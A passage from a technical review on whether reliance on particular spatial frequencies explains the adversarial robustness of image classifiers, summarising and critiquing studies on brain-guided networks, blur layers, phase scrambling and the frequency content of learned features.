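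### Preferences copied from animal brains

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, studied two networks, one trained to resemble the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice and the other that of monkeys. V1 is the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. The mouse network was a ResNet-18 trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, with an extra loss term that trained it to represent two images similarly if they had produced similar responses in mouse V1. The monkey network was a VGG-19 trained on greyscale TinyImageNet images and also trained to predict the responses of neurons in monkey V1.

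The attack searched for the smallest L-infinity perturbation that made the network give a particular wrong label.

| | Mouse network | Its ordinary counterpart | Monkey network | Its ordinary counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget at which half the attacks succeed | 2.89/255 | 1.25/255 | 2.46/255 | 1.84/255 |
| Half-power frequency (cycles per pixel) | 0.316 | 0.442 | 0.306 | 0.316 |
| Reversal frequency (share of the maximum) | 0.371 | 0.528 | 0.376 | 0.426 |

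A perturbation's half-power frequency is the frequency below which half of its power lies. It would be about 0.40 cycles per pixel if the power were spread evenly over all waves. Compared with that even spread, attacks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network have slightly more power at high frequencies, and attacks on the mouse network have more at low frequencies.

Li and colleagues measured the reversal frequency without attacking the networks. They made hybrid images that combine the low frequencies of a picture from one class with the high frequencies of a picture from another. As they raised the frequency dividing the two, the networks switched from naming the high-frequency picture to naming the low-frequency one. The mouse network switched at about 6 cpi and its ordinary counterpart at about 8.5 cpi. Because the two parts of each hybrid show clearly different objects, this is a better test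 of which band determines a network's answer when the two conflict than Zhang and colleagues' test, which used closely related spider classes.

The mouse network fits the theory that relying on low frequencies makes a network robust, but the monkey network fits it less well. The perturbation budget needed to fool the monkey network rose by a third, while its half-power frequency fell by only 0.01, less than the variation between images. Li and colleagues suggest that monkey V1 also encodes robust features that are not low-frequency. They estimate V1 neurons prefer about 2.7 cpi in the images shown to the mice and about 16.3 cpi in those shown to the monkeys, which would explain why the mouse network shifted further toward low frequencies.

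They then compared six ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with networks that others had trained to resist attacks or corruptions. All the robust networks had lower half-power frequencies than the ordinary ones, and networks with lower half-power frequencies took larger perturbations to fool. ImageNet networks showed the same trend. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* also reports that units inside robust models prefer frequencies closer to those of macaque V1 than units inside non-robust models do.

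These comparisons are all correlational, and they don't all favour the lowest frequencies. The biologically inspired networks in *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (2022) used a mix of low and middle frequencies and were much more robust to fog and reduced contrast than adversarially trained networks.

### A fixed blur and a blurred training set

Li and colleagues also imposed the preference directly, by putting a fixed blurring layer in front of a ResNet-18 and training the network behind it. The layer replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights that follow a bell curve of standard deviation σ. It multiplies a wave of f cycles per pixel by

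$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$$

The chosen Gaussian blur layer, with σ = 1.5 pixels, kept accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images near 90 per cent. It passes a wave of 4 cycles per image (cpi) at half its strength and a wave of 8 cpi at 6 per cent. An attacker can still compute gradients through the layer but gets almost no effect from fine waves.

Li and colleagues describe the resulting robustness as on a par with that of more sophisticated training methods. As they increased the blur's σ from 1 to 3 pixels, accuracy on corrupted images rose and then fell. The blurred networks predicted the behaviour of other robust networks less well on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and Li and colleagues suggest that some robust features of larger images are not entirely low-frequency.

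This seems to contradict a result from Binxiao Huang and colleagues, whose network trained on low-pass CIFAR-10 images was only 0.05 per cent accurate under PGD. One difference is that their network was tested without a filter, so an attacker could use high frequencies as well as the low ones the network relied on.

The other difference is the size of the attack. Huang and colleagues used a budget of 8/255. The smallest perturbations that fooled the mouse network averaged 3.09/255, with a standard deviation of 1.61/255, so an attack of 8/255 would fool it on nearly every image too. At that budget, a network that needs twice the usual perturbation looks the same as one with no robustness. Huang and colleagues' result rules out robustness comparable to that from adversarial training, but not a small gain.

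### Filtering inside an adversarially trained network

Bu, Huang and Cui (2023), in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, argue that filtering the input throws away information the network needs. They filter the signals between layers instead. Their module makes a low-pass copy x̂ of a layer's output x and mixes the coarse and fine parts with a weight α:

$$\alpha\,\hat{x} + (1-\alpha)(x - \hat{x})$$

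The network learns a separate α between 0.5 and 1 for each channel, so it can never favour the fine part. Bu and colleagues gradually lower the filter's cut-off during training, so the network can use the whole spectrum at first and mostly low frequencies later.

They always combined the module with adversarial training. The table gives accuracies in per cent for networks with and without the module. AutoAttack is the standard set of attacks described earlier, here with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Imagenette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

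| Dataset and network | Clean images, without | Clean images, with | AutoAttack, without | AutoAttack, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 47.4 | 49.3 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 85.3 | 86.0 | 51.4 | 51.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 57.8 | 58.8 | 22.4 | 25.2 |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | 60.2 | 60.2 | 27.4 | 27.8 |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 59.3 | 60.5 |

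The module also raised accuracy under PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack in each of these comparisons. The gains are small, though larger for the smaller network.

Another of their experiments suggests that most of the gain does not come from preferring low frequencies. They fixed α at various values and measured accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10. At α = 0.5 the x̂ terms cancel and the module only halves the signal, so it has no frequency preference. Accuracy was 53.9 per cent at that setting, 54.2 per cent at α = 1, which keeps only the coarse part, and 54.8 per cent with learned weights. These figures appear to be for models trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, which scored 52.5 per cent without the module. If so, the module provides more than half of the 2.2-point gain even when it has no frequency preference. Accuracy was still 53.2 per cent at α = 0.1,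 which favours fine detail.

The learned weights don't show a strong preference either. In the wide network, they averaged 0.69, 0.70 and 0.77 in the three stages, close to 0.75, the midpoint of the permitted range. Bu and colleagues interpret the higher average in the last stage as a sign that deeper layers benefit most from low frequencies.

Huang and colleagues improved on standard adversarial training by a similar amount, 1.1 to 3.9 points, without preferring any frequency band. They added a penalty for differences between the Fourier transforms of the network's outputs for an attacked image and for its clean original.

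### The band that people use

The small perturbations that fool networks hardly affect people, so a model might also be trained to prefer the frequencies people use. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) measured these frequencies by noise masking. If noise confined to one band makes an object unrecognisable, the viewer must have been relying on that band.

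The researchers turned ImageNet photographs grey, reduced their contrast to 20 per cent and added noise in one of seven frequency bands. Each band was an octave wide, so its upper limit was twice its lower one. Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted the images into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. For each band, the researchers found how strong the noise had to be to reduce accuracy to 50 per cent. They then fitted a bell curve to the results and measured its centre and width.

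The curve for people was one octave wide and centred near 39.6 cpi, covering roughly 28 to 56 cpi. Earlier experiments had found a band of about the same width for letters and striped patterns. The networks' bands were much wider, from 2.3 octaves for a vision transformer to 6.0 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise at some high and low frequencies therefore impaired the networks but not people.

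One octave is also about the narrowest width this experiment could detect, because the test bands were an octave apart. The fitted human curve is well above zero at only two of the seven bands, those centred on 28 and 56 cpi. When the researchers fitted a curve to each person separately, the average width was 1.43 octaves. The contrast with networks still holds, but the one-octave figure for humans is only approximate.

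Subramanian and colleagues compared ResNet-50s adversarially trained against L2 perturbations of increasing size, and found that the more robust networks had wider frequency bands, further from the human one. Among these networks, the width, centre and peak sensitivity of the band together explained 66 per cent of the variation in accuracy under attack.

That percentage is less impressive than it sounds. With only ten networks in the series, three unrelated properties would explain a third of the variation by chance, on average. An appendix lists the three most strongly trained networks as too inaccurate on the low-contrast images to be tested, and with the remaining seven, three unrelated properties would explain half. The attack also used an L-infinity budget of 0.1, or about 25/255. When Subramanian and colleagues repeated the analysis at the more common 4/255, the correlation between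 width and robustness disappeared for adversarially trained networks. They think the attack had become too weak to reveal differences between strongly and weakly trained networks.

They suggest that networks with narrower bands might be more robust, and among networks without adversarial training, those with narrower bands tended to be more accurate under attack. But adversarial training, the most effective way of making networks robust, widened the band.

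A wider band also seems hard to reconcile with the finding that adversarially trained networks rely on low frequencies. The low contrast of the test images may partly explain this. Adversarially trained networks do poorly at low contrast, so their accuracy starts closer to the 50 per cent threshold and weaker noise in any band pushes it below. This makes the band look wider even if the network's preference among frequencies has not changed.

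Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, corrected for this by dividing accuracy under noise by accuracy on the same low-contrast images without noise. They tested 48 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, using the whole ImageNet validation set and all 1,000 classes. They also measured how much accuracy each network kept under low-pass and high-pass filtering.

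None of these measures predicted performance on all the tests, which included ordinary test images, corruptions, sketches and PGD attacks. Many correlations from earlier studies disappeared when the networks had the same architecture, and some differed in strength or reversed between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Unexpectedly, Gavrikov and Keuper also found a correlation between reliance on high frequencies and generalisation. Performance under PGD was mostly unrelated to performance on the other tests, so a frequency preference that helps with one kind of robustness need not help with another.

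### Eleven networks and their attack spectra

In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested both candidates, low frequencies and the human band, first by looking for correlations and then by changing the networks' preferences directly. They began with 11 ResNet-18s trained on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. Seven were also trained to make their internal representations of images resemble brain scans of people looking at photographs. Each of the seven used scans of a different area of the visual system, from V1 to the higher-level temporal-occipital area (TO).

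The other four networks were controls. One had no extra objective, one had random noise as its target, and two had brain responses matched to the wrong images. Networks guided by higher areas were more robust than those guided by earlier ones, and all seven guided networks were more robust than the controls.

To measure each network's reliance on each octave, Shao and colleagues attacked it with PGD at 4/255, kept the perturbations that succeeded, and calculated the share of their power in each octave. They measured robustness with a combined score for accuracy under attack at seven budgets from 1/255 to 7/255. They then correlated the change in each octave's share with the gain in robustness, both relative to the network with no extra objective. Each correlation included ten networks.

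| Frequency band (cpi) | Share of all waves in a 224-pixel image | Rank correlation with robustness gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.08% | 0.87 | 0.001 |
| 7–14 | 0.9% | −0.67 | 0.033 |
| 28–56 (human band) | 15% | 0.98 | below 0.001 |
| 56–112 | 59% | −0.81 | 0.004 |

Robust networks had more of the perturbation power in the human band and at the lowest frequencies, and less in the highest octave. They also had less between 7 and 14 cpi, which doesn't fit a simple rule that lower frequencies are better. The evidence for that octave is the weakest, since its p-value of 0.033 would not be significant after correcting for the six bands tested. The pattern was much the same with other perturbation budgets, with an L2 attack and with a one-step attack.

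The correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence for the human band than it looks, because the guided networks form a sequence from early to late visual areas and robustness rises along it. Any property that changes steadily along that sequence will correlate strongly with robustness, even if it doesn't contribute to robustness. The bands are also not independent. Their shares add up to 100 per cent, so a rise in one means a fall in at least one other.

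### Scrambling all but one band

Shao and colleagues then used phase scrambling to train new networks to prefer particular bands. Every wave in an image has a strength and a phase, which is the position of its stripes. Edges appear where the stripes of many waves line up. Phase scrambling keeps each wave's strength but shifts its stripes to a random position, so the wave's energy remains but the shapes disappear.

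To leave a chosen band intact, they mixed the original phase φ of each wave with a random phase φ_r:

$$\phi' = \angle\left(M e^{i\phi} + (1-M)\, e^{i\phi_r}\right)$$

The mask M is 1 for waves whose phase is unchanged, 0 for waves whose phase is fully scrambled, and between 0 and 1 at the edges of the band. The symbol ∠ denotes the phase of the resulting number.

Unlike a low-pass image, a scrambled image keeps its high frequencies at their usual strength, but they carry no information about the object, so training rewards the network for ignoring them. Shao and colleagues also tried ordinary filtering, which shifted the network's reliance on different frequencies less precisely and did not improve robustness.

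They scrambled 30 per cent of the training images for a weak preference and 50 per cent for a strong one, and left the test images unchanged. They trained five ResNet-18s per condition, each from a different random starting point. Two conditions used masks based on Gaussian blur. With a blur of 1.5 pixels, the setting used by Li and colleagues, the mask's value is 0.5 at 28 cpi and 0.06 at 56 cpi, so it also preserves part of the human band. Earlier gains from blurring could therefore have come from the human band instead of the lowest frequencies. They designed the experiment to separate these two explanations.

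| Band left intact | Robustness compared with a network trained on unscrambled images |
|---|---|
| Human band | Lower, and lower still with the stronger preference |
| Below 3.5 cpi | Comparable or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies, one width of blur | Comparable or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies, several widths of blur | Comparable or slightly higher |
| Human band in some images, below 3.5 cpi in others | Lower |

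The training changed the networks' preferences, since their attack spectra rose in the targeted bands. But training networks to prefer the human band, which had the strongest correlation with robustness, made them easier to fool. The last row is perhaps the most informative, because those networks had attack spectra closest to those of the brain-guided networks and were still less robust than the baseline.

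The centre frequency of the human-band mask is unclear. The printed formula puts it at 4.5 on an octave scale, which is 22.6 cpi if the scale starts at 1 cpi, or 39.6 cpi if it starts at 1.75 cpi, as it does for Subramanian and colleagues. Shao and colleagues measured a rise in reliance in the human band, which suggests that they also started at 1.75 cpi.

Training networks to prefer low frequencies improved robustness so little that the paper describes the result inconsistently. The results section describes these networks as comparable to the baseline or slightly more robust, while the methods section describes all the frequency-biased networks as comparable or less robust.

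To compare low-frequency networks directly with the guided ones, Shao and colleagues retrained two kinds with nearly the same recipe as the guided networks, which started from pretrained weights. For the first kind, they had to scramble 80 per cent of the images to get a strong enough preference for frequencies below 3.5 cpi. This network's reliance shifted toward low frequencies about twice as much as the guided networks' did, yet it was no more robust than any of them. The second kind, trained with several widths of blur, shifted up to four times as much and was about as robust as the network guided by the lateral occipital area (LO), whose reliance on low frequencies had hardly changed.

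Shao and colleagues conclude that low-frequency preference can explain only a limited part of the benefit of brain guidance. However, matching the LO-guided network may be a bigger gain than "modest" suggests, because LO comes sixth in their list of seven areas and they report that robustness rises along the visual system. The argument from the size of the shifts also assumes that more preference should bring more robustness, but Li and colleagues found that accuracy on corrupted images falls when the blur is too strong. The combined condition avoids both problems because its shift resembled that of the guided networks.

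### Scrambling a single band

Shao and colleagues also tested whether the human band is necessary for robustness, even if a preference for it doesn't help. They reversed the masks, scrambling either the human band or the frequencies below 3.5 cpi and leaving the rest of the image intact. Both made the networks less robust, but scrambling the lowest frequencies reduced robustness more, so the human band is not uniquely necessary.

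The lowest frequencies contain only about 40 of the image's 50,000 waves per colour channel, but these are among the strongest. Scrambling them fills the image with large, random patches of light and dark, which teaches the network to rely on finer patterns. Shao and colleagues note that a network that loses one band can compensate with others, including high frequencies. Some of the lost robustness may be due to the network's reliance on those other bands.

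The human band may have lowered robustness for a similar reason. It contains nearly 200 times as many waves as the range below 3.5 cpi, so a network has more weak waves to combine into fragile features like those Goh built. This explanation is consistent with the results, but the experiments do not test it.

### Where a network looks and what it extracts

Shao and colleagues suggest that their training taught the networks which frequencies to use, but not which patterns to use within them. Brain guidance may teach a network to use particular patterns that happen to lie in the human band and at low frequencies. A network trained to prefer the same bands can learn other patterns in them that predict the label but are easy to disrupt.

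To check this, they compared how networks and brains represent images. For each pair among 1,000 images, they measured how different the two were in a network's last internal layer and in one person's brain scans, and correlated the two sets of differences. Most frequency-biased networks were no more similar to the brain than the baseline was. A strong preference for low frequencies, with several widths of blur, slightly raised the similarity to V1 and the intermediate area V4. The guided networks were much more similar to the brain, as expected, since they were trained on brain responses.

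A result from Huang and colleagues supports the same conclusion without any brain data. They tested CIFAR-10 networks on images that kept only the central 8 by 8 square of the Fourier map, a sixteenth of the components. The adversarially trained network was 57.8 per cent accurate, the network trained on low-pass images 45.3 per cent and the naturally trained one 17.9 per cent. On the wider square that matched its training filter, the low-pass network was more accurate than the adversarially trained one. Both of these networks depend on low frequencies, but the low-pass network uses patterns that are more predictive and far more sensitive to small perturbations.

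A linear score shows how two networks can have the same frequency preference and different robustness. Its margin is the size of the score divided by the length of its weights. Take an image whose coefficients for two coarse waves are 3 and 1:

| Weights | Score | Length of weights | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 4 | 1.41 | 2.8 |
| 1 and −1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.4 |

Both scores put equal weight on the two waves, so an L2 attack on either one would have the same power spectrum. If a positive score is correct, both give the right answer, but fooling the second takes a perturbation only half as large. The spectrum shows how strongly a network weights each wave, but not whether the weights match the pattern in the image.

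Attack spectra are also a limited measure of which frequencies a network relies on. They come from the same kind of attack as the robustness score, and because each spectrum is scaled to total 100 per cent, it stays the same if the network becomes less sensitive at every frequency by the same proportion. Shao and colleagues did not use noise masking or hybrid images to check whether the new preferences also governed how the networks classified unattacked photographs.

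The experiments cover one small architecture and 50 classes, and they create the preference in one way, by changing the training images. In the main experiments, at least half of those images were ordinary photographs, so a network could still benefit from fine detail. Shao and colleagues also point out that the frequency preferences of brain cells may come from how the visual system is wired, which changing the training images might not reproduce.

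The fixed blurring layer of Li and colleagues comes closer to building a frequency preference into the network. But the layer also changes the gradients used in both training and the attack, so Shao and colleagues caution that its benefit may not come from the frequency preference alone.

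## What frequency says about a single learned feature

Shao and colleagues trained a network to prefer the right frequency bands, but this did not make it robust, probably because every band contains many patterns, some fragile and some not. It is easier to determine whether frequency explains fragility for one feature at a time. The answer is exact for a linear feature, and the same reasoning holds approximately for the features of a deep network.

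### Learning from wrongly labelled images

The best evidence that fragile features help to predict the label is a relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They took each training image x, picked a wrong class t, and searched within a small budget for the altered image that an ordinary network would most confidently assign to t:

$$x_{adv} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} L(x', t)$$

They then gave the altered image the label t. To a person, the resulting training set looks full of mistakes, such as dogs labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

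In one version of the experiment, the label t was random, and in the other it followed a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog "cat". The fixed rule is the harder test because the visible shapes predict the wrong label. A network that learned from the shapes would classify clean images of dogs as cats and get almost everything wrong. The table gives accuracy on clean test images in per cent. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

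| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, random wrong labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The networks could only have learned this from the perturbations, which must therefore contain patterns that predict the class in ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on a fixed-rule set made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from it were easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50, which suggests that different networks learn many of the same fragile patterns.

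Part of the random-label result has another explanation. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, points out that a small perturbation also shifts robust features slightly towards the target class, and a network can learn from that shift when the labels are otherwise random. He trained a linear model on only ten features from a robust linear classifier. It reached 23.5 per cent on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on the random-label set, and 6.8 per cent after training on the fixed-rule set, which is below the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Goh compares the 23.5 with a total of 88 per cent, but that appears to be the Restricted ImageNet figure. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3 per cent, so the leak is a larger part of the result than he suggests. The fixed-rule result does not have this problem, because the robust features in that set still point to the original class.

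Some perturbations carry no transferable pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* tests each adversarial image on four more networks, trained the same way from different random starting points. If their predictions also change, the attack has probably altered a feature of the data. If not, it has found a bug in one network. After random flipping, cropping, rotation and recolouring, 95 per cent of ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label, while 86 per cent of those built to fool only one network went back to the correct label. Bugs were common at small perturbation budgets, while larger attacks mostly changed features. The average spectrum of a set of successful perturbations therefore mixes features with bugs, in proportions that depend on the budget.

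### Are these the invisible high frequencies?

Yin and colleagues thought the patterns in the relabelling experiment were probably related to the faint high frequencies that their own networks had used to classify ImageNet. They reasoned that many patterns in photographs correlate with the label, that ordinary training doesn't discourage networks from using the ones that are easily disrupted, and that networks in both experiments used patterns people can't see.

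They did not test the connection, and no published test seems to exist. One could test it by making the fixed-rule set several times, each time confining the perturbation to a different frequency band, and comparing how much the networks learn from each version. Random labels would be a poor choice, because robust coarse features could leak into the set and make the low band look more predictive than it is.

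Existing evidence suggests the high band would not be the only one to work. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network spread about evenly over all frequencies. Zhang and colleagues found label information in every ring of the ImageNet spectrum and could attack an ordinary network in each ring. Invisible patterns also need not be fragile, because a pattern made of thousands of faint waves can be hard to see and still have a total length several times the attacker's budget.

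### The exact loss for a linear feature

For a linear feature f(x) = w·x scaled to variance one, an attacker with an L2 budget of ε lowers the feature's usefulness by exactly ε times the length of w, by Goh's formula. The DCT only changes the axes, so w has the same length in pixels and in frequencies. The loss therefore doesn't depend on which frequencies the weights are at.

Frequency comes in through the scaling. Suppose that the image's coefficient at frequency k has spread (standard deviation) s_k, and that the coefficients are uncorrelated. If ŵ_k is the feature's weight at that frequency, variance one means

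$$\sum_k \hat{w}_k^2\, s_k^2 = 1$$

A feature that reads a single wave must then have the weight 1/s_k, and it loses ε/s_k. Natural images vary less at high frequencies, so a high-frequency feature needs a larger weight to vary as much as a low-frequency one. The table assumes a budget ε of 0.5 and a spread s_k of 5/k, which corresponds to the usual power exponent of 2.

| Frequency k | Spread | Weight needed | Usefulness lost |
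|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |

With labels of +1 and −1, a feature with variance one has a usefulness of at most 1, and reaches 1 only if it always equals the label. At k = 10 and above, the attack reduces usefulness by at least 1, so no feature that uses only one of these waves can be robustly useful at this budget. Combining waves does not help. If every wave in a feature has a spread of at most 0.5, the squared weights must add up to at least 4 to give the feature variance one, and the attack again reduces usefulness by at least 1.

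Under these assumptions, high frequencies are fragile because their variance is small. The effect is stronger in real photographs than in the table. For one colour channel of CIFAR-10, the spread estimated earlier was about 1 between 1 and 2 cpi, which gives a loss of 0.5, and about 0.13 between 8 and 16 cpi, which gives a loss of almost 4.

### Fragile coarse features and robust fine ones

The argument does not run in reverse, because a band with a lot of variance can contain directions with very little. Take the coarsest wave in the red channel and the same wave in the green channel. In photographs the two usually rise and fall together, since a bright area is bright in both. Suppose each has a spread of 5 and their correlation is 0.99. Their difference, scaled to unit length, has a variance of

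$$5^2 \times (1 - 0.99) = 0.25$$

and hence a spread of 0.5. A feature that reads this difference has the same loss as the wave at k = 10, although it reads nothing except the coarsest frequency. The attack on it is a faint tint. On a CIFAR-10 image, a length of 0.5 split between the two channels changes each value by about three steps out of 255.

A fine feature can also be robust if the coefficients of its waves are correlated. If 100 fine waves have perfectly correlated coefficients, each with a spread of 0.5, their combined coefficient has a spread of √100 × 0.5 = 5, and a feature that measures it loses only 0.1. This could happen if a scanner left the same fine grid on every image at varying strength. Robustness depends on the spread of the data along the feature's direction, which the power spectrum gives only when the waves are uncorrelated.

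Under an L-infinity budget, the penalty uses the sum of the absolute weights instead, which depends on how the weights are distributed over the image. For a striped wave covering N pixels, this sum is about 0.9√N times the length of w at almost every frequency. On one channel of a CIFAR-10 image with a budget of 8/255, the loss is about 0.9/s_k, or 0.18 at k = 1 and 1.8 at k = 10 with the spreads in the table. Fine waves again lose more only because their spread s_k is smaller.

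For a feature confined to a 3 by 3 patch, the sum is at most three times the length of w, compared with nearly 29 times for the wave. Two features that lose equally under an L2 attack can therefore differ almost tenfold under an L-infinity attack. The patch feature loses less, and it has no single frequency, because a pattern that small spreads over much of the spectrum.

### From linear features to learned ones

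A deep network computes features that are not linear, but over a small enough distance each one behaves almost like a linear feature whose weights are its gradient. If f still has variance one,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \approx \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] - \epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$$

For an L-infinity budget, the sum of the gradient's absolute values replaces the gradient's length. The approximation gets worse as the budget grows, because the gradient changes as the input moves. As with a linear feature, the approximate loss depends on the size of the gradient and not on its frequency.

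The variance argument, however, no longer shows that fine features have large gradients. Suppose a texture feature separates "furry" images from "smooth" ones. Both have the same 1,000 fine waves with independent random coefficients of mean zero, but the spread of the coefficients is 0.1 in furry images and 0.05 in smooth ones. No linear feature of these waves predicts the class, because every coefficient averages zero in both classes. The total length of the fine part does predict it, because it is about 3.2 in furry images and 1.6 in smooth ones, with very little variation within each class.

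A feature that measures this length, scaled to variance one, has a usefulness of almost 1. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can change the length by at most 0.5, which lowers the usefulness by at most 0.63, leaving at least 0.37. The feature is therefore robustly useful even though it reads only high frequencies. Shunxin Wang and colleagues may have seen a similar effect when classes with texture shortcuts held up better than others under a weak attack.

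Learned features also mix frequency bands, and a feature's sensitivity can be divided among the bands differently from its variance. Suppose a linear feature reads one coarse wave with a spread of 5 and one fine wave with a spread of 0.5, and each supplies half of the feature's variance. If that variance is 1, the weights are 0.14 and 1.41. The fine wave has 99 per cent of the squared weight, so the gradient is almost entirely high-frequency, and an attacker would put nearly all of the perturbation there. Yet half of the feature's variation from one photograph to the next comes from the coarse wave. Gradients and attacks measure the feature's sensitivity to each band, while removing a band from test images comes closer to measuring how much of the variation that band supplies.

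Some features do not belong to any particular frequency range. Yin and colleagues cite a version of MNIST in which the position of a single pixel encodes the correct label. Networks learn to use this pixel and do badly without it. The Fourier transform of a single pixel has the same magnitude at every frequency.

### Fine patterns and fast responses

A feature can also be fragile because it has a high response frequency, meaning that its value changes quickly as the image changes. This can happen however coarse the image pattern is. Suppose the feature is sin(2πa), where a is the coefficient of the coarsest wave in the image. A perturbation of length 0.5 along that wave shifts the sine by half a cycle, which reverses the feature's sign on every image but makes only a smooth, faint change in shading.

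The main finding of the spectral bias literature is that networks tend to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. This does not imply that they learn coarse image patterns before fine ones. When Shunxin Wang and colleagues put one class's distinctive waves in the highest-frequency quarter of the spectrum, a ResNet-18 learned that class first.

The two kinds of frequency may still be connected in practice. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied CLIP models whose response they could make smoother or rougher. In the convolutional models, they replaced the usual sharp-cornered activation function with a family of rounded versions. To measure sensitivity, they gradually replaced one frequency band of an image with the same band from an image of another class and added up the changes in the model's score, relative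 to the distance between the two bands.

In the smaller of two ResNet models, sensitivity to low frequencies barely changed with the smoothest activation (from 3.28 to 3.22), while sensitivity to high frequencies fell from 2.06 to 1.33. In the larger model, high-frequency sensitivity fell from 7.45 to 3.00, though it rose at one of the intermediate settings. A vision transformer showed the same trend more weakly. A smoother response was thus associated with greater sensitivity to coarse patterns relative to fine ones.

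After further training on each task, the models with a rougher response withstood PGD and similar direct attacks better, while the smoother ones did better on unfamiliar kinds of image and against adversarial examples made for another model. One possible reason is that roughness is measured along a path between two natural images, but an attacker can move in other directions. A smoother activation may also give the attacker a more reliable gradient, which would make the same attack stronger.

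### Frequency profiles of gradients and filters

Krishnamachari and colleagues did the most systematic work on the frequency content of gradients, calculating the share of the gradient's power in each ring of frequencies. In ordinary networks, this share peaked at high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and at low frequencies on SVHN. Among ImageNet models, the gradients of the convolutional network InceptionV3 leaned towards low frequencies, and those of a vision transformer towards middle and high ones. Adversarial training moved the peak to low frequencies on all the datasets. The spectra of PGD perturbations resembled these gradient profiles.

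Like the attack spectra of Shao and colleagues, the profile leaves out the overall size of the gradient, which determines how much usefulness a single feature loses. The profile also describes the gradient of the whole network's loss, which mixes many features. Krishnamachari and colleagues average the three colour channels first, so a feature that weights red and green equally in opposite directions, like the tint above, cancels out of the profile.

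They also used the profile to change networks. They added a term to the training loss that penalises the share of gradient power outside a chosen range, for example

$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda \sum_{k > N/6} P_k$$

where P_k is the share in ring k and N is the width of the image. This version pushes the gradient towards low frequencies, and others push it towards the middle or the high end. The table shows accuracy in per cent for ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10, on whole test images and on copies that keep only the frequencies within a radius r.

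| Training | Whole images | r = 11 | r = 7 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 78.1 | 24.9 | 18.6 |
| Gradient pushed to low frequencies | 87.1 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 78.3 |
| Gradient pushed to high frequencies | 93.5 | 76.4 | 34.5 | 25.1 |
| Adversarial | 81.6 | 80.2 | 76.1 | 67.5 |

The network with the low-frequency gradient kept most of its accuracy on very blurry images, so its gradient profile matches the frequencies it uses on clean images. The network in the third row has a mostly high-frequency gradient, yet it did better than the ordinary network on the two blurriest sets, so its profile does not match the frequencies it uses. This is consistent with the feature that mixes a coarse wave with a fine one, whose gradient understates its dependence on the coarse wave.

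Krishnamachari and colleagues tested these networks on filtered, shuffled and corrupted images, but their main results do not include accuracy under attack. On 25 classes of ImageNet, the ordinary network was 44.6 per cent accurate in fog and the adversarially trained one 13.7 per cent. Two other networks, trained with a weaker and a stronger penalty that pushed their gradients towards low frequencies, scored 43.5 and 46.7 per cent. A shift of the gradient towards low frequencies therefore need not reduce accuracy in fog. Yin and colleagues would explain a drop like the adversarially trained network's by a preference for low frequencies, but on this dataset something else about adversarial training probably causes most of it.

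Other researchers have studied the frequency content of a network's convolution kernels, or filters. *Exploring Frequency Domain Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) varied the proportion of low-, middle- and high-frequency filters in the first layer, which barely affected accuracy on clean images but had a larger effect on corrupted ones. *Robust Learning with Frequency Domain Regularization* (Guo and Ouyang, 2020) constrained the spectra of filters throughout the network, learned the permitted range during training, and reported better resistance to adversarial perturbations.

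A filter's frequency is hard to translate into an image frequency beyond the first layer. In the last stage of a standard ImageNet ResNet, a 224-pixel image is reduced to a 7 by 7 grid of cells spaced 32 pixels apart. The finest pattern a filter can detect there alternates from cell to cell, so one cycle spans 64 pixels, or 3.5 cpi. Each cell may hold the strength of a fine texture such as fur, so a high-frequency filter in this layer can respond to a coarse arrangement of fine detail.

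No study seems to have compared the frequency content of many learned features in a deep network with the usefulness each loses under attack. Goh's plot of linear features for trucks and frogs comes closest, but the robustness it shows is just the spread of the data along each direction, so the fine directions came out as less robust because the images vary least along them. A test in a deep network would require scaling each unit to variance one, attacking it directly, and recording the size and frequency content of its gradient. At small perturbation budgets, the gradient's size nearly determines the loss of usefulness, so the useful result would be how well frequency content predicts that size.
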